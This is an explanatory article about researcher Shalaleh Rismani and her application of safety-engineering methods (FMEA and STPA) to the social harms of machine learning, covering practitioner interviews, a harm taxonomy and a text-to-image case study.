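# Shalaleh Rismani on applying system safety engineering to machine learning harms

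## Career, robot ethics surveys and the two safety methods

Shalaleh Rismani is a researcher at McGill University in Montreal who works on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence. She trained as a mechanical engineer and came to AI through robot ethics. In most of her research, she examines whether the methods engineers use to keep aircraft, cars and nuclear plants safe can also identify the social harms of machine learning before anyone suffers them. Machine learning software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its social harms include distributing resources unfairly and spreading stereotypes about groups of people.

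The question matters because people often recognise harm from machine learning only after it has happened. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) point out in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* that reducing the harm is harder and more expensive by then. Safety engineering took shape around the Second World War, when military operators realised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. Fields such as aerospace and medical devices have since used it to reduce accidents. But a stereotype in a search result is harder to recognise and count than a plane crash, so the record in aerospace does not establish that safety engineering would work for AI.

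### From mechanical engineering to AI ethics

Rismani earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a master's in biomedical engineering, both at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. On her website, she says her interest in design began at Shad Valley, a Canadian summer programme for school students, where she first learned about the human-centred methods of the design firm IDEO. By 2015 she was working with the Open Roboethics initiative, a volunteer think tank at UBC. She later co-founded Generation R, a small AI ethics consultancy. BCBusiness' *It's a Good Thing* describes her as an adjunct professor at UBC in the same period.

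She then moved to McGill for a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. She worked in the Responsible Autonomy and Intelligent Systems Ethics lab of AJung Moon, the roboticist who had founded the Open Roboethics initiative. She also did research at Google during her doctorate, and the 2022 preprint lists both affiliations. She has since finished the degree. Mila, the institute where many of Montreal's AI researchers work, lists her as a postdoctoral researcher at McGill in its profile *Shalaleh Rismani* as of November 2026.

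According to the Open Roboethics Institute's *About Us* page, Moon started the think tank in 2012 to find out what the public thought about robots in healthcare, war and transport. In 2017 it became a nonprofit, the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI), with Moon, Rismani, and the philosopher and engineer Jason Millar as directors. Generation R began as its sister consultancy and later merged back into it. Moon led ORI until 2022, then handed it to the present team, in which Rismani is executive director. Since 2021 the institute has set up student reading groups at three Canadian universities and run competitions in which teams design the behaviour of a household robot.

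ORI's most recent policy work concerns jobs. In 2024 and 2025, ORI and the Canadian Robotics Council consulted people from industry, unions, universities and government. In *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation*, Rismani, Moon and colleagues (2026) report that participants agreed that automation projects disappoint when managers consult workers only after choosing the machines. They want governments to fund "automation stewards", workers trained to speak for their colleagues from the first discussion of a robot onwards. The submission does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how broad the agreement was.

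### The 2015 poll on autonomous weapons

ORI's early work consisted largely of public opinion polls. The best documented is an international poll on lethal autonomous weapons, which decide to use lethal force without a human. ORI compared them with remotely operated weapons, such as most military drones of the time, where a person at a distance decides. ORI had a legal reason to poll the public. The Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war, puts people under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience" where existing law does not cover a case, as may well happen with a new kind of weapon.

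Moon led the design of the survey. The Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) credits Rismani, Millar and Moon with the data analysis and the report, and also lists Rismani as a translator. Volunteers produced 14 language versions of the questionnaire, counting two written forms of Chinese, and shared the link. In April 2015, Robohub's *Should robots make life/death decisions* (2015) invited anyone to take part. By November, the survey had drawn 1,002 respondents from 54 countries. Their average age was 34, and 11% of those who completed the survey had served in the military.

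| Answer | Share | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Would not support their own country using autonomous over remotely operated weapons | 71% | 1,000 |
| Would rather be attacked by remotely operated than by autonomous weapons | 60% | 1,002 |
| All types of autonomous weapon should be banned internationally | 67% | 957 |
| Autonomous weapons should not be developed or used | 56% | 915 |
| Autonomous weapons should not be used for offence | 85% | 915 |

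The 85% combines the 56% who rejected the weapons outright with those who would develop them but never use them and those who would allow them only for defence. So more than a quarter of the respondents who opposed offensive use were still willing to see the weapons built.

The respondents were volunteers who came across a link and clicked on it, not a random sample, and people who read robotics news or already feel strongly about weapons are more likely to do that. The countries were also very unevenly represented. The United States and Canada supplied 370 people between them, while 49 of the countries together supplied about 420, an average of fewer than nine each. Nobody can use such a sample to estimate what share of humanity, or of Mexico, wants a ban, and adding more volunteers of the same kind would not help. On its results page, *Public Opinion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*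 (2015), the Open Roboethics initiative acknowledged that it lacked representative numbers from all 54 countries and confined its conclusion to "our respondents". The university's press office was less careful, and opened UBC News' *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (2015) with the claim that public opinion is against such weapons.

The sample is better suited to comparing answers within the same group of people. More respondents objected to their own side using autonomous weapons (71%) than to facing them (60%). ORI randomised the order of those two questions, so the order is an unlikely explanation. While 67% would ban every type, only 56% said that nobody should develop or use them. Only 42 people dropped out between these two questions, too few to account for the gap. The wording probably explains it, because the question about a ban supposed that certain types were going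 to be banned and asked which ones, which nudges people towards naming something. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, a paper from the same year (2015), addresses this framing problem and includes ORI's poll among the surveys it examines.

A later poll with proper sampling had similar results. Ipsos, a market research company, surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries in December 2020, with samples representative of the general population in 18 of them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% opposed autonomous weapons, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, paid for the poll, so the sponsor was not neutral either. Still, the results suggest that the views of ORI's volunteers were not very different from other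 people's. Moon had already taken the 2015 results to Geneva, where she addressed a United Nations weapons meeting, according to Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to the United Nations CCW* (2015).

### The toolkit and a safety regulator

From 2017 the group turned from asking the public about robots to advising organisations building AI. In 2019 it published its consulting method as a free toolkit, Foresight into AI Ethics. Adamson, Charles and colleagues describe in *AI in Healthcare* how graduate students in health informatics at the University of Toronto then helped to produce a healthcare version.

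The toolkit has eleven steps in three phases. As the Open Roboethics Institute's *Foresight into AI Ethics in Healthcare (FAIE-H)* (2020) explains it, a team has to work through three subjects:

- People: who has a stake in the system, and how do these groups relate to one another and to the technology?
- Values: what matters to each group, and to society?
- Technology: how will the new system affect those people and the things they value?

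The team treats each conflict between values as an ethical issue. It then sorts the issues by whether a design change, a business decision or communication could address them, which produces a "roadmap" for the project. ORI recommends a mixed team, for instance a data scientist, a product manager and someone from communications, and warns that the work takes far longer than filling in a checklist. ORI intends the toolkit for the early stages of a project, not as an audit.

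The method grew out of work for Technical Safety BC, which oversees the safety of boilers, lifts and electrical systems in British Columbia. The organization wanted a machine learning system to predict where hazards were likely, so that its safety officers would go where they were most needed. Technical Safety BC has written that employees worried about privacy, risks the algorithm might miss, and their jobs. In 2017 it hired Generation R to assess the project.

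Rismani (2018) presented the findings in a set of slides, *How can we design ethical AI systems*. On autonomy, the consultants noted that officers used their own expertise and local contacts to decide what to inspect, and that a ranked list of sites could displace that judgement. They advised paying attention to how the system presents its output, giving officers a way to send feedback, and discussing the change openly. On fairness, they were concerned that if officers recorded faults inconsistently, or inspected some contractors more than others, the system would learn those habits as if they were facts about danger. They advised making data entry consistent, deciding what fairness means in the organisation, and monitoring for discriminatory patterns. Rismani told BCBusiness that she had helped an unnamed safety-inspection client with the same kind of project to leave out data such as a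 contractor's location or level of schooling and use only technical attributes.

The client received 31 points to consider and five priority recommendations, according to the Open Roboethics Institute's *Predictive Algorithms to Support Frontline Worker Decisions*. The client then developed bias monitoring and a policy for what staff should do when they find something in the data they weren't looking for. Two of its executives praised the assessment warmly, which is good evidence that the work was useful to management. The case study does not compare inspections, errors or officers' experience before and after the assessment, so it is unknown whether the advice prevented any harm.

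### Harm, failure, hazard and loss

In the same slides, Rismani defined AI ethics risk as the probability of ethical harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard. This is an engineer's definition, and it anticipates her later work. Her examples were less precise. The harms ranged from "societal issues" to financial loss for the company, and the sources of harm were broad topics such as transparency, fairness and privacy, which are hard to test for. Safety engineers use narrower terms, which can be explained using a bicycle as an example.

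Suppose a cyclist rides down a hill towards a crossing and hits a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The broken wrist is the *harm*. A *failure* is something that did not work as it should, such as a brake cable that snapped, and a *failure mode* is the specific way a part, function or step can go wrong. A *hazard* is a state of the system that could lead to harm, such as the bicycle moving too fast to stop before the crossing. A snapped cable can cause this hazard, but it can also arise when nothing has failed, for example when the brakes work but the road is wet and the rider is in a hurry.

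A *loss* is the violation of something that a stakeholder values. The pedestrian has lost some health. If parents nearby now keep their children indoors, they have lost the use of the street, even though no one in those families was hurt. The term is useful for AI because it is broad enough to cover people who may lose privacy, income or standing without any physical injury. A *sociotechnical harm* is an adverse experience of people or communities that arises from a technical system together with its social setting. For example, an inspection algorithm would cause such a harm if it kept sending officers to the same contractors because officers had always gone there, even if it ran exactly as its programmers intended.

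### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, is the older of the two methods that Rismani has tried on AI. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to a United States military procedure of 1949, which Ford brought into the car industry in the 1970s. Engineers have also used it on the space shuttle and on American nuclear plants. It divides a system into pieces and asks how each can go wrong. Rismani and her co-authors set out seven steps, shown here for a bicycle brake with invented scores:

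1. List the functions of the part, or the steps of the process. The brake slows the wheel when the rider pulls the lever.
2. Identify the failure modes of each function. The cable can snap, or the pads can wear smooth.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10. A snapped cable leaves the wheel with no brake at all (9). Worn pads lengthen the stopping distance (6).
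4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur. Rust in the cable is uncommon (3), while pads wear with ordinary use (7).
5. Identify the controls that would reveal the failure and score how hard it is to detect, with 10 for the least detectable. The cable rusts out of sight (7). Anyone can see a worn pad (2).
6. Multiply the three scores to get the Risk Priority Number (RPN). The cable gets 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 and the pads get 6 × 7 × 2 = 84.
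7. Recommend actions and start with the highest number. The cable comes first.

The 2022 preprint prints the scale in step five backwards, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected. Reversing the detection scores in this example (7 becomes 4, and 2 becomes 9) gives the cable 108 and the pads 378, so the mechanic would attend to the visible problem and leave the hidden one. Even with the correct scale, a fatal failure that almost never happens (10 × 1 × 4) gets the same RPN as a trivial one that happens constantly (1 × 10 × 4), though most people would not treat the two alike.

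### System Theoretic Process Analysis

System Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations in it. NASA, the nuclear industry and aviation have all used the method. It has four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts identify the stakeholders and what they value, and from that the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the bicycle, one loss is injury to a pedestrian, and one hazard is a bicycle that cannot stop before the crossing.
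2. Draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. The rider controls the bicycle by steering and braking, and gets feedback by seeing the road and feeling the speed. The city controls the rider, loosely, through signs and speed limits, and gets feedback from accident reports.
3. Go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe. An *unsafe control action* leads to a hazard because someone gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. The rider might not brake, might brake hard on ice, might brake too late, or might let go too soon.
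4. Write *loss scenarios* that explain why each unsafe action might occur. The rider brakes late because a parked van hides the crossing. The city has not moved the parking space because people report collisions and not near misses, so it believes that the crossing is safe.

No part of the bicycle failed in that last scenario, and a list of its components would not have included the parked van. The main difference between the methods is that FMEA examines a system part by part and leaves the analyst to imagine how the parts interact, while STPA starts with the interactions, which Leveson's approach treats as the source of many accidents. FMEA has the advantage of ending with a ranking, whereas STPA assigns no likelihoods, so a team with forty loss scenarios and two weeks still has to decide which to work on. Rismani and colleagues treat the two as complementary, which seems right for machine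 learning, where a team may need to find both a faulty data pipeline and an institution that has stopped listening to complaints.

### "How do AI systems fail socially?"

Rismani first applied FMEA to AI in a 2021 paper with Moon, *How do AI systems fail socially?* They built on Millar's idea of a *social failure mode*, in which a device can meet its specification and still break the norms of the people around it. In her talk *How Do AI Systems "break" Socially and Ethically*, Rismani described the resulting method as a Social FMEA. It keeps the structure of FMEA but is used to find social and ethical failures when an AI system interacts with a human partner. She illustrated it with what she called a simple proof of concept.

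The inspection algorithm in British Columbia illustrates the change, although it is not her example. In a conventional FMEA, analysts would ask how the system might miss a dangerous boiler. In a social FMEA, they would also ask how officers might come to distrust their own judgement, or take each prediction as a comment on their competence, even when the predictions are correct. These failures are hard to score. Engineers can estimate how often a cable snaps from past records, but there is no comparable record of officers losing confidence, and the officers and their managers may disagree by several points about how severe it is.

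*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which cites Rismani's work on safety engineering, broadens the idea of a failure mode further. It uses the term "sociotechnical failure modes" for the ways a system, its makers, its users or the surrounding social structures harm someone. Under this definition, a failure doesn't have to occur in a part of the machine, so the analysis is similar to STPA's use of a control structure.

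A proof of concept by a method's inventors cannot show whether other people would find the method workable. In 2022, Rismani and six co-authors looked for studies of what machine learning practitioners thought of using FMEA on social and ethical risks, and found none.

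## Interviews with practitioners and a taxonomy of harms

Rismani and colleagues therefore interviewed 30 practitioners who assessed, managed or studied the social and ethical risks of machine learning in industry. The researchers used "social and ethical risk" to mean adverse effects on users, society and the environment. They wanted to learn how companies handled these risks and what practitioners thought of FMEA and STPA. The paper appeared in 2023 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction.

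### Thirty interviews at six companies

The participants were eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. All had held their jobs for at least a year. The team first invited people they knew of through their networks or conference papers, then asked each participant to recommend others. Rismani conducted all the interviews between June and August 2022, and most took about an hour.

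Rismani began by asking how participants defined, assessed and reduced risk in their own work. She then introduced the two methods using non-AI examples, a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. She explained each method in about five minutes, and participants then spent about ten minutes discussing how they would apply its steps to a machine learning system they had already assessed. She alternated which method came first so that neither had a consistent advantage. Two interviews ran out of time for one of the methods, so 29 people discussed FMEA and 29 discussed STPA.

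### How companies handled risk

The participants did not share a definition of what they were managing. They spoke of harm to users or society, of breaches of their company's published AI principles and, less often, of human rights violations. A product manager observed that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. A team that confuses the two will struggle with FMEA, which treats a failure and its effect separately. But many participants saw value in keeping the definition loose, because a strict one could exclude the harms of a technology that nobody has used yet.

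The way practitioners assessed harms varied from project to project. They usually started by listing possible harms, based on reading about similar technologies and brainstorming about best and worst cases. Engineers added tests, such as whether a model performed worse for some groups, and one said that every project needed its own tests. Managers looked at how product teams worked. People at four of the six companies described a formal ethics review. After a launch, though, practitioners had no rigorous way to discover harms and depended on users, journalists or outside auditors to report them.

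Incentives often discouraged teams from fixing the problems an assessment had found. Companies rewarded product teams for launching and research teams for publishing, and a risk assessment could delay both. The ethicists and social scientists who noticed a problem often worked outside the product team and had to persuade its engineers to make changes, some of which would take months or years. Responsibility was also unclear. A programme manager described teams that set their own standards of fairness and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" One product manager did not know whether the research team or the product managers should check that a shared dataset was representative.

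These problems have persisted. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies, reports meaningful progress over six years but also limited training, uneven support from employers and too few tools that suit day-to-day work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites several studies in which the industry's pace and pursuit of profit discouraged practitioners from responsible AI work. The findings on incentives are therefore unlikely to be limited to six companies in one summer.

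### What practitioners made of FMEA and STPA

The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. A few said that FMEA resembled exercises they already did. They found it easy to name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds unfavourably to postcodes in poorer areas, but doubted that they could ever name them all.

Participants' main complaint about FMEA was that it has no step for considering who uses a system and where. One researcher called it "very agnostic to the socio-technical context at first glance". Participants wanted a step for identifying whom each failure affects, and were unsure how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society. The Risk Priority Number depends on whose interests the analyst considers, because a failure that barely matters to the company may be severe for a user.

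Participants thought STPA handled context better, since it starts from stakeholders and what they value. But an ethicist warned that a diagram of control and feedback has to replace social relations with simplified stand-ins, which would be inadequate. Participants also did not know how much a control structure should include. It could cover a company's internal processes or the people who use its product, and it was hard to see where to draw the boundary for ecological harm. One participant, however, thought a diagram would help by limiting an otherwise endless list of risks.

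STPA would also require more training. Many participants already knew something like FMEA but were less familiar with thinking about feedback between many parts of a system. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before trying it. A product manager said that both methods "are so far from where our engineering culture is at".

Both methods were hard to apply to a model with no fixed use. FMEA starts with a list of functions, which is manageable for an app that logs what people eat, but one researcher pointed out that a large language model's functions have no clear boundaries inside the model. STPA requires analysts to know who the stakeholders are, and a general-purpose chatbot could affect almost anyone.

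The participants gave first impressions. None had expertise in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis. They did not have time to comment properly on loss scenarios, the last step of STPA. Four of the six companies were large multinationals, most participants lived in North America, and confidentiality limited what some could disclose. People who do difficult work without clear guidance may also welcome almost any structure an interviewer offers. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners would be willing to try these methods, but they don't show that either method finds harms a team would otherwise miss. The criticisms are probably more informative than the praise, since they are more specific and draw on what participants knew about their own companies.

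### A less hopeful study

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people for half an hour each: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. They had approached 37 people, and suspect that some were reluctant to take part because knowing about a risk can make a company liable for it. Interviewees with more experience of hazard analysis had more complaints about it.

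Interviewees said that formal hazard analysis happened mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Teams tended to track hazards in spreadsheets, and one team left its designer out of the discussion "because he doesn't have AI in his title". One interviewee had tried a hazard analysis method of their own at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. A consultant described a client that had trouble training and supporting staff in STPA.

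Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing hazard tools do not readily fit how teams build machine learning systems, and that practitioners need new ones. They also thought the old methods could be adapted, so they differ from Rismani and colleagues mostly in emphasis. Both studies found that speed, poor incentives and a narrow choice of participants are obstacles. Eight interviews cannot establish how common these problems are. But the client had trouble with STPA in practice, which supports what Rismani's participants predicted after only a five-minute introduction to the method.

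Neither FMEA nor STPA can determine whether a technology is good for society, however well a team applies them. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA might reveal that it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, and STPA might reveal that nobody who uses it can correct a mistake. Fixing both problems would make the software slightly safer, but it would not address the objection that a machine should not assign people a gender at all.

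### Who could run a hazard analysis

The product manager who found the methods far from engineering culture also thought companies would need to hire a new type of person to use them. Rismani had already been studying who companies were hiring. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022) examines the jobs of people companies employ to find and reduce the social and ethical risks of AI. It later appeared at the 2023 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

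They searched three job websites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, added postings from mailing lists, and collected 94 in total. Of these, 79 met their criteria, which required a job in industry or a nonprofit that involved putting AI ethics into practice. They also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. From this material they identified seven roles:

| Role | Postings | Interviews | Main skills |
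|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Programming, research, communication |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | Facilitation, research methods, knowledge of regulation |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Data analysis, testing models for fairness |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Software and machine learning development, system safety |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Business judgement, work with stakeholders |
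| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Interpreting laws and policies |
| Director | 4 | 2 | Strategy, building relationships |

A few people and postings did not fit any of these. One posting was for a "safety specialist" who would test systems built on large language models for failures and errors, a narrower task than a hazard analysis.

The skills needed for a hazard analysis were mostly spread across different jobs. Employers asked for knowledge of system safety in engineering postings, most of which put little weight on communication. But STPA starts by finding out what stakeholders value, and employers looked for the ability to work with stakeholders mainly in social science researchers and managers. A company using STPA would probably need a small team rather than one expert. Rismani and Moon make a similar point about the whole field. Employers asked for many disciplines at once, while the people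 Rismani and Moon interviewed usually specialised in one or two and were good at working with others.

Job postings describe the candidates employers want, who may differ from the people they hire. Most of the manager postings that specified a degree listed a technical one, yet most of the managers interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy. The pair interviewed no engineers, so the finding about safety skills is based on eight job postings. All the material was in English and came from North America and Europe. Even a well-chosen team might lack support, since several interviewees had to keep justifying spending on ethics work, and some described burnout, especially at smaller companies.

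More recent job postings suggest that the work still does not belong to one profession. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analyses 1,143 American postings for privacy staff, 51% of which mention AI. These mentions are spread across compliance, legal and governance work rather than concentrated in a separate occupation. A company that hires this way might assign a hazard analysis to a privacy officer who has never done one.

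### Building a taxonomy of harms

Whoever runs the analysis needs terms for what could go wrong. The interview paper ended by calling for taxonomies of harm, failure and hazard, and Rismani was already working on one for harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2023) classifies the harms described in earlier research. The paper, also presented at AIES in 2023, has eleven authors, with Renee Shelby of Google Research first and Rismani second.

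They conducted a scoping review, which maps what a field has written about a subject. Searching a large index of computing literature for terms such as "algorithmic harm" produced 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. Following citations and searching the output of nonprofits and professional bodies added 125 more sources, for a total of 210. The authors then excluded 38 that were off the subject or not available in full, which left 172. Two researchers recorded how each source described harm, and the team grouped the descriptions into five types:

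| Type of harm | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational: a system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural facts | Searches for names common among Black people bring up more adverts that mention arrest |
| Allocative: a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, so some people see fewer homes |
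| Quality-of-service: a system works worse for some groups | Alienation; increased labour; loss of a service or benefit | People change how they speak so that voice software will understand them |
| Interpersonal: a system damages relations between people or communities | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | A man uses an app to interfere with his former partner's car |
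| Social system: a system has harmful effects on society at large | Information, cultural, political and civic, socio-economic, and environmental harms | Training models consumes large amounts of energy |

The first three types already had accepted names in machine learning research, and the authors kept them. The last two types are much broader because they group 66 and 68 codes, while each of the others groups 14 or fewer. A team that writes "interpersonal harm" on a form therefore gives little information unless it also names a subtype.

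The types of harm also overlap. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. These errors are a quality-of-service harm when someone has to repeat a request to a phone. They can become an allocative harm if an employer uses the same software to process video applications, because an applicant may miss out on a job. Shelby and colleagues therefore encourage analysts to look for several harms in one system instead of choosing the best label.

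### Limits and later use

"Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems" acknowledges that its sources were mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook. The taxonomy therefore leaves out much of what community groups have said about algorithms, and may miss harms that matter outside the West. The paper also warns that a list can narrow its users' thinking, since a team that has considered every heading may think it has finished. It advises against treating the taxonomy as complete or using it only to add up how harmful a system is.

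Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that the AI literature sometimes uses "harm" for what a system does and sometimes for the effects on people, and they cite the taxonomy as one example. The criticism seems fair for representational harms. "Stereotyping social groups" describes an output, whereas the harm is what the output does to people's standing or to how others see them. A test that counts stereotyped sentences measures only the output. Safety engineers would want to separate outputs from their effects, for the same reason that they distinguish a hazard from a harm.

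Other researchers have nonetheless found the taxonomy useful. *ECHO* (2025) adopts it in a participatory method for anticipating harm from biased AI. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) used it to sort 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, most from papers published between 2017 and 2023. All five types of harm had some measures, but there were none for technology-facilitated violence or for cultural, political or socio-economic harm. The team also found no study that traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced.

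New harms may also take years to reach the academic literature. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort about 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. One of their categories, grief after a company discontinued or changed an AI companion, was missing from the different expert taxonomy they used for comparison. In the list by Shelby and colleagues, this grief would come under diminished health and well-being, but few teams reading that heading in 2023 would have thought of it. Reddit is also an incomplete source. Its users are disproportionately young, male and American, and too few posts discussed the centralisation of power for it to get a category.

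## FMEA and STPA applied to a text-to-image tool

The practitioners in the interviews wanted evidence that safety engineering worked on machine learning before they tried it. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, AIES 2023) gave them a first worked example by applying FMEA and STPA to text-to-image tools, which generate pictures from written prompts. The tools were those of 2022 and early 2023, such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, so the case shows how the methods work but is not a guide to current image generators.

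The team left FMEA and STPA unchanged to see whether they would find social and ethical risks, even though engineers had not designed either method to do so.

### Workshops, interviews and three scopes

Engineers who carry out these analyses usually work for the company that makes the product and know it well, but Rismani and her co-authors had to gather the information first. They held three 90-minute sessions with 15 artists from six countries, all of whom had worked professionally for at least a year and had used text-to-image tools. The artists described how they used the tools, discussed possible harms after a presentation of Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, and suggested ways to reduce those harms.

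The team also interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models or managed their release, and asked them not to reveal anything confidential. The team therefore relied on public documentation for Google's Parti model for the details of data preparation. Four of the six authors worked at Google Research, and Rismani was a part-time intern there.

They chose three parts of the process to analyse, which they called scopes:

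- Preparing the training data, from the choice of source datasets to a finished training set.
- Combining the model with two filters, one that blocks unsuitable prompts and one that blocks unsuitable images.
- Using the finished tool, with a filmmaker who makes a storyboard for a client as the example.

Rismani led one FMEA and one STPA for each scope, six analyses in all. She spent 10 to 12 hours on each, not counting the workshops and interviews, and three co-authors commented on successive versions. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) later used this case as one of three for adapting STPA to AI.

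### Scoring a filter for sensitive data

Parti's documentation lists six filtering steps. They remove records with sensitive data, text in other languages, "adult" images, text associated with such images, captions that match their images poorly, and text that is mostly numbers. For each step, the analysts asked whether the filter might not work at all, might work only partly, might remove too much or might do something nobody intended. This gave them 22 failure modes. The paper prints the scores for three of them, all concerning the filter for sensitive data:

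| Failure mode | Cause | How the team would notice | Severity × occurrence × detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering, so sensitive data enters the training set | Nobody required a filter | Developers check before training starts | 10 × 4 × 2 | 80 |
| Inadequate filtering, so some sensitive data gets through | Wrong thresholds | Developers monitor what the model generates | 9 × 7 × 5 | 315 |
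| Over-filtering, so the training set is too small | Wrong thresholds | Developers monitor how much data the filter removes | 8 × 7 × 2 | 112 |

The most severe failure, no filtering, has the lowest RPN. This is partly sensible, because a team that checks for the filter before training will probably notice that it is missing. But over-filtering has the same detection score of 2. It ranks higher only because its occurrence score is 1.75 times as large (7 against 4), while the severity score for no filtering is only 1.25 times as large (10 against 8). The ranking results from multiplying the scores, and nobody decided that the difference in likelihood should outweigh the difference in severity.

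That multiplication is not valid because the scores are ordinal. Like finishing places in a race, they give an order but not the distances between places. If the team relabelled the top level of severity 15 instead of 10, the levels would keep the same order and meanings, but having no filter would score 15 × 4 × 2 = 120 and overtake over-filtering. Changing its detection score from 2 to 3 would also move it above over-filtering. Inadequate filtering would stay first in either case, so the top of this ranking is more trustworthy than the rest.

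Engineers knew about this problem long before 2023. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", partly because it treats ranks as quantities. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) adds that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be an RPN. Several of these, including 60 and 72, can each come from 24 combinations of scores.

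In a joint handbook, the American car industry body AIAG (2019) and its German counterpart replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of the three scores. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. In the version reprinted in *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021), all three failures of the sensitive-data filter would be high priority. The team would still have to choose which to fix first, but it would have to act on each one or explain in writing why its existing controls were good enough.

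An RPN threshold could leave the worst failure unaddressed. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, notes that some customers require suppliers to deal with every failure above a set RPN, and advises against the practice. With a threshold of 100, a company would have to fix over-filtering but could ignore having no filter at all for sensitive data.

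Even with a better formula, someone would have to decide whose view of severity counts. A severity score of 8 for a training set that is too small reflects a developer's priorities, and someone whose medical records might be in the data would probably score it much lower. *The ML FMEA in Action* describes a later version of the method with criteria for severity, occurrence and detection written for machine learning. These criteria should make scores more consistent between teams, but multiplying the scores would raise the same difficulty.

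The failure with the highest RPN has occurred in a real dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its creators had tried to protect people's privacy, but it still contained credit card and passport numbers. The researchers estimate that it includes at least 136,000 images of résumés and that the face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces.

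Judging by CommonPool, a detection score of 5 may also be too optimistic. That score is based on developers noticing leaks by monitoring their model. But users have downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets more than two million times, and the people who filtered the data cannot monitor every model that others train on it.

### A requirement that arrives too late

For the STPA of the same scope, the analysts derived six losses from what the artists and developers said they valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. STPA can trace hazards only to losses on this list, which omits privacy and artists' income, although the FMEA of the same process starts with sensitive data and the paper's introduction to the case mentions concern about artists' livelihoods. People whose photographs and documents might end up in a training set would probably have named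 privacy, but they took no part in the study.

From the six losses, the analysts identified three hazards:

- The training set contains low-quality pairs of text and images, which threatens creativity, efficiency, quality and reputation.
- It contains harmful content, which threatens accessibility, quality and reputation.
- It does not represent a diverse range of people and subjects, which threatens diversity, accessibility, efficiency and reputation.

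The analysts then drew a control structure with two groups of people and one automated process. The responsible ML team, which handles ethical and legal questions, tells the product team what the filters must do. The product team designs the filters and sets their thresholds, and the filters act on the data. The analysts asked how each of four control actions could be unsafe and identified 22 unsafe control actions (UCAs).

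In one UCA, the responsible ML team gives its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. The analysts linked this UCA to all three hazards because the missing filters might have removed poor captions or harmful images, or kept the data more varied.

Testers who examined only the finished model would miss this problem. Suppose they found the model reproducing private information. They might trace this to a missing filter, add the filter and retrain the model. But if the company keeps the same schedule, the requirements will be late for the next training set too. The testers couldn't tell from the model or the filters' code that one team had been waiting to hear from another, and every filter the product team did build might work perfectly.

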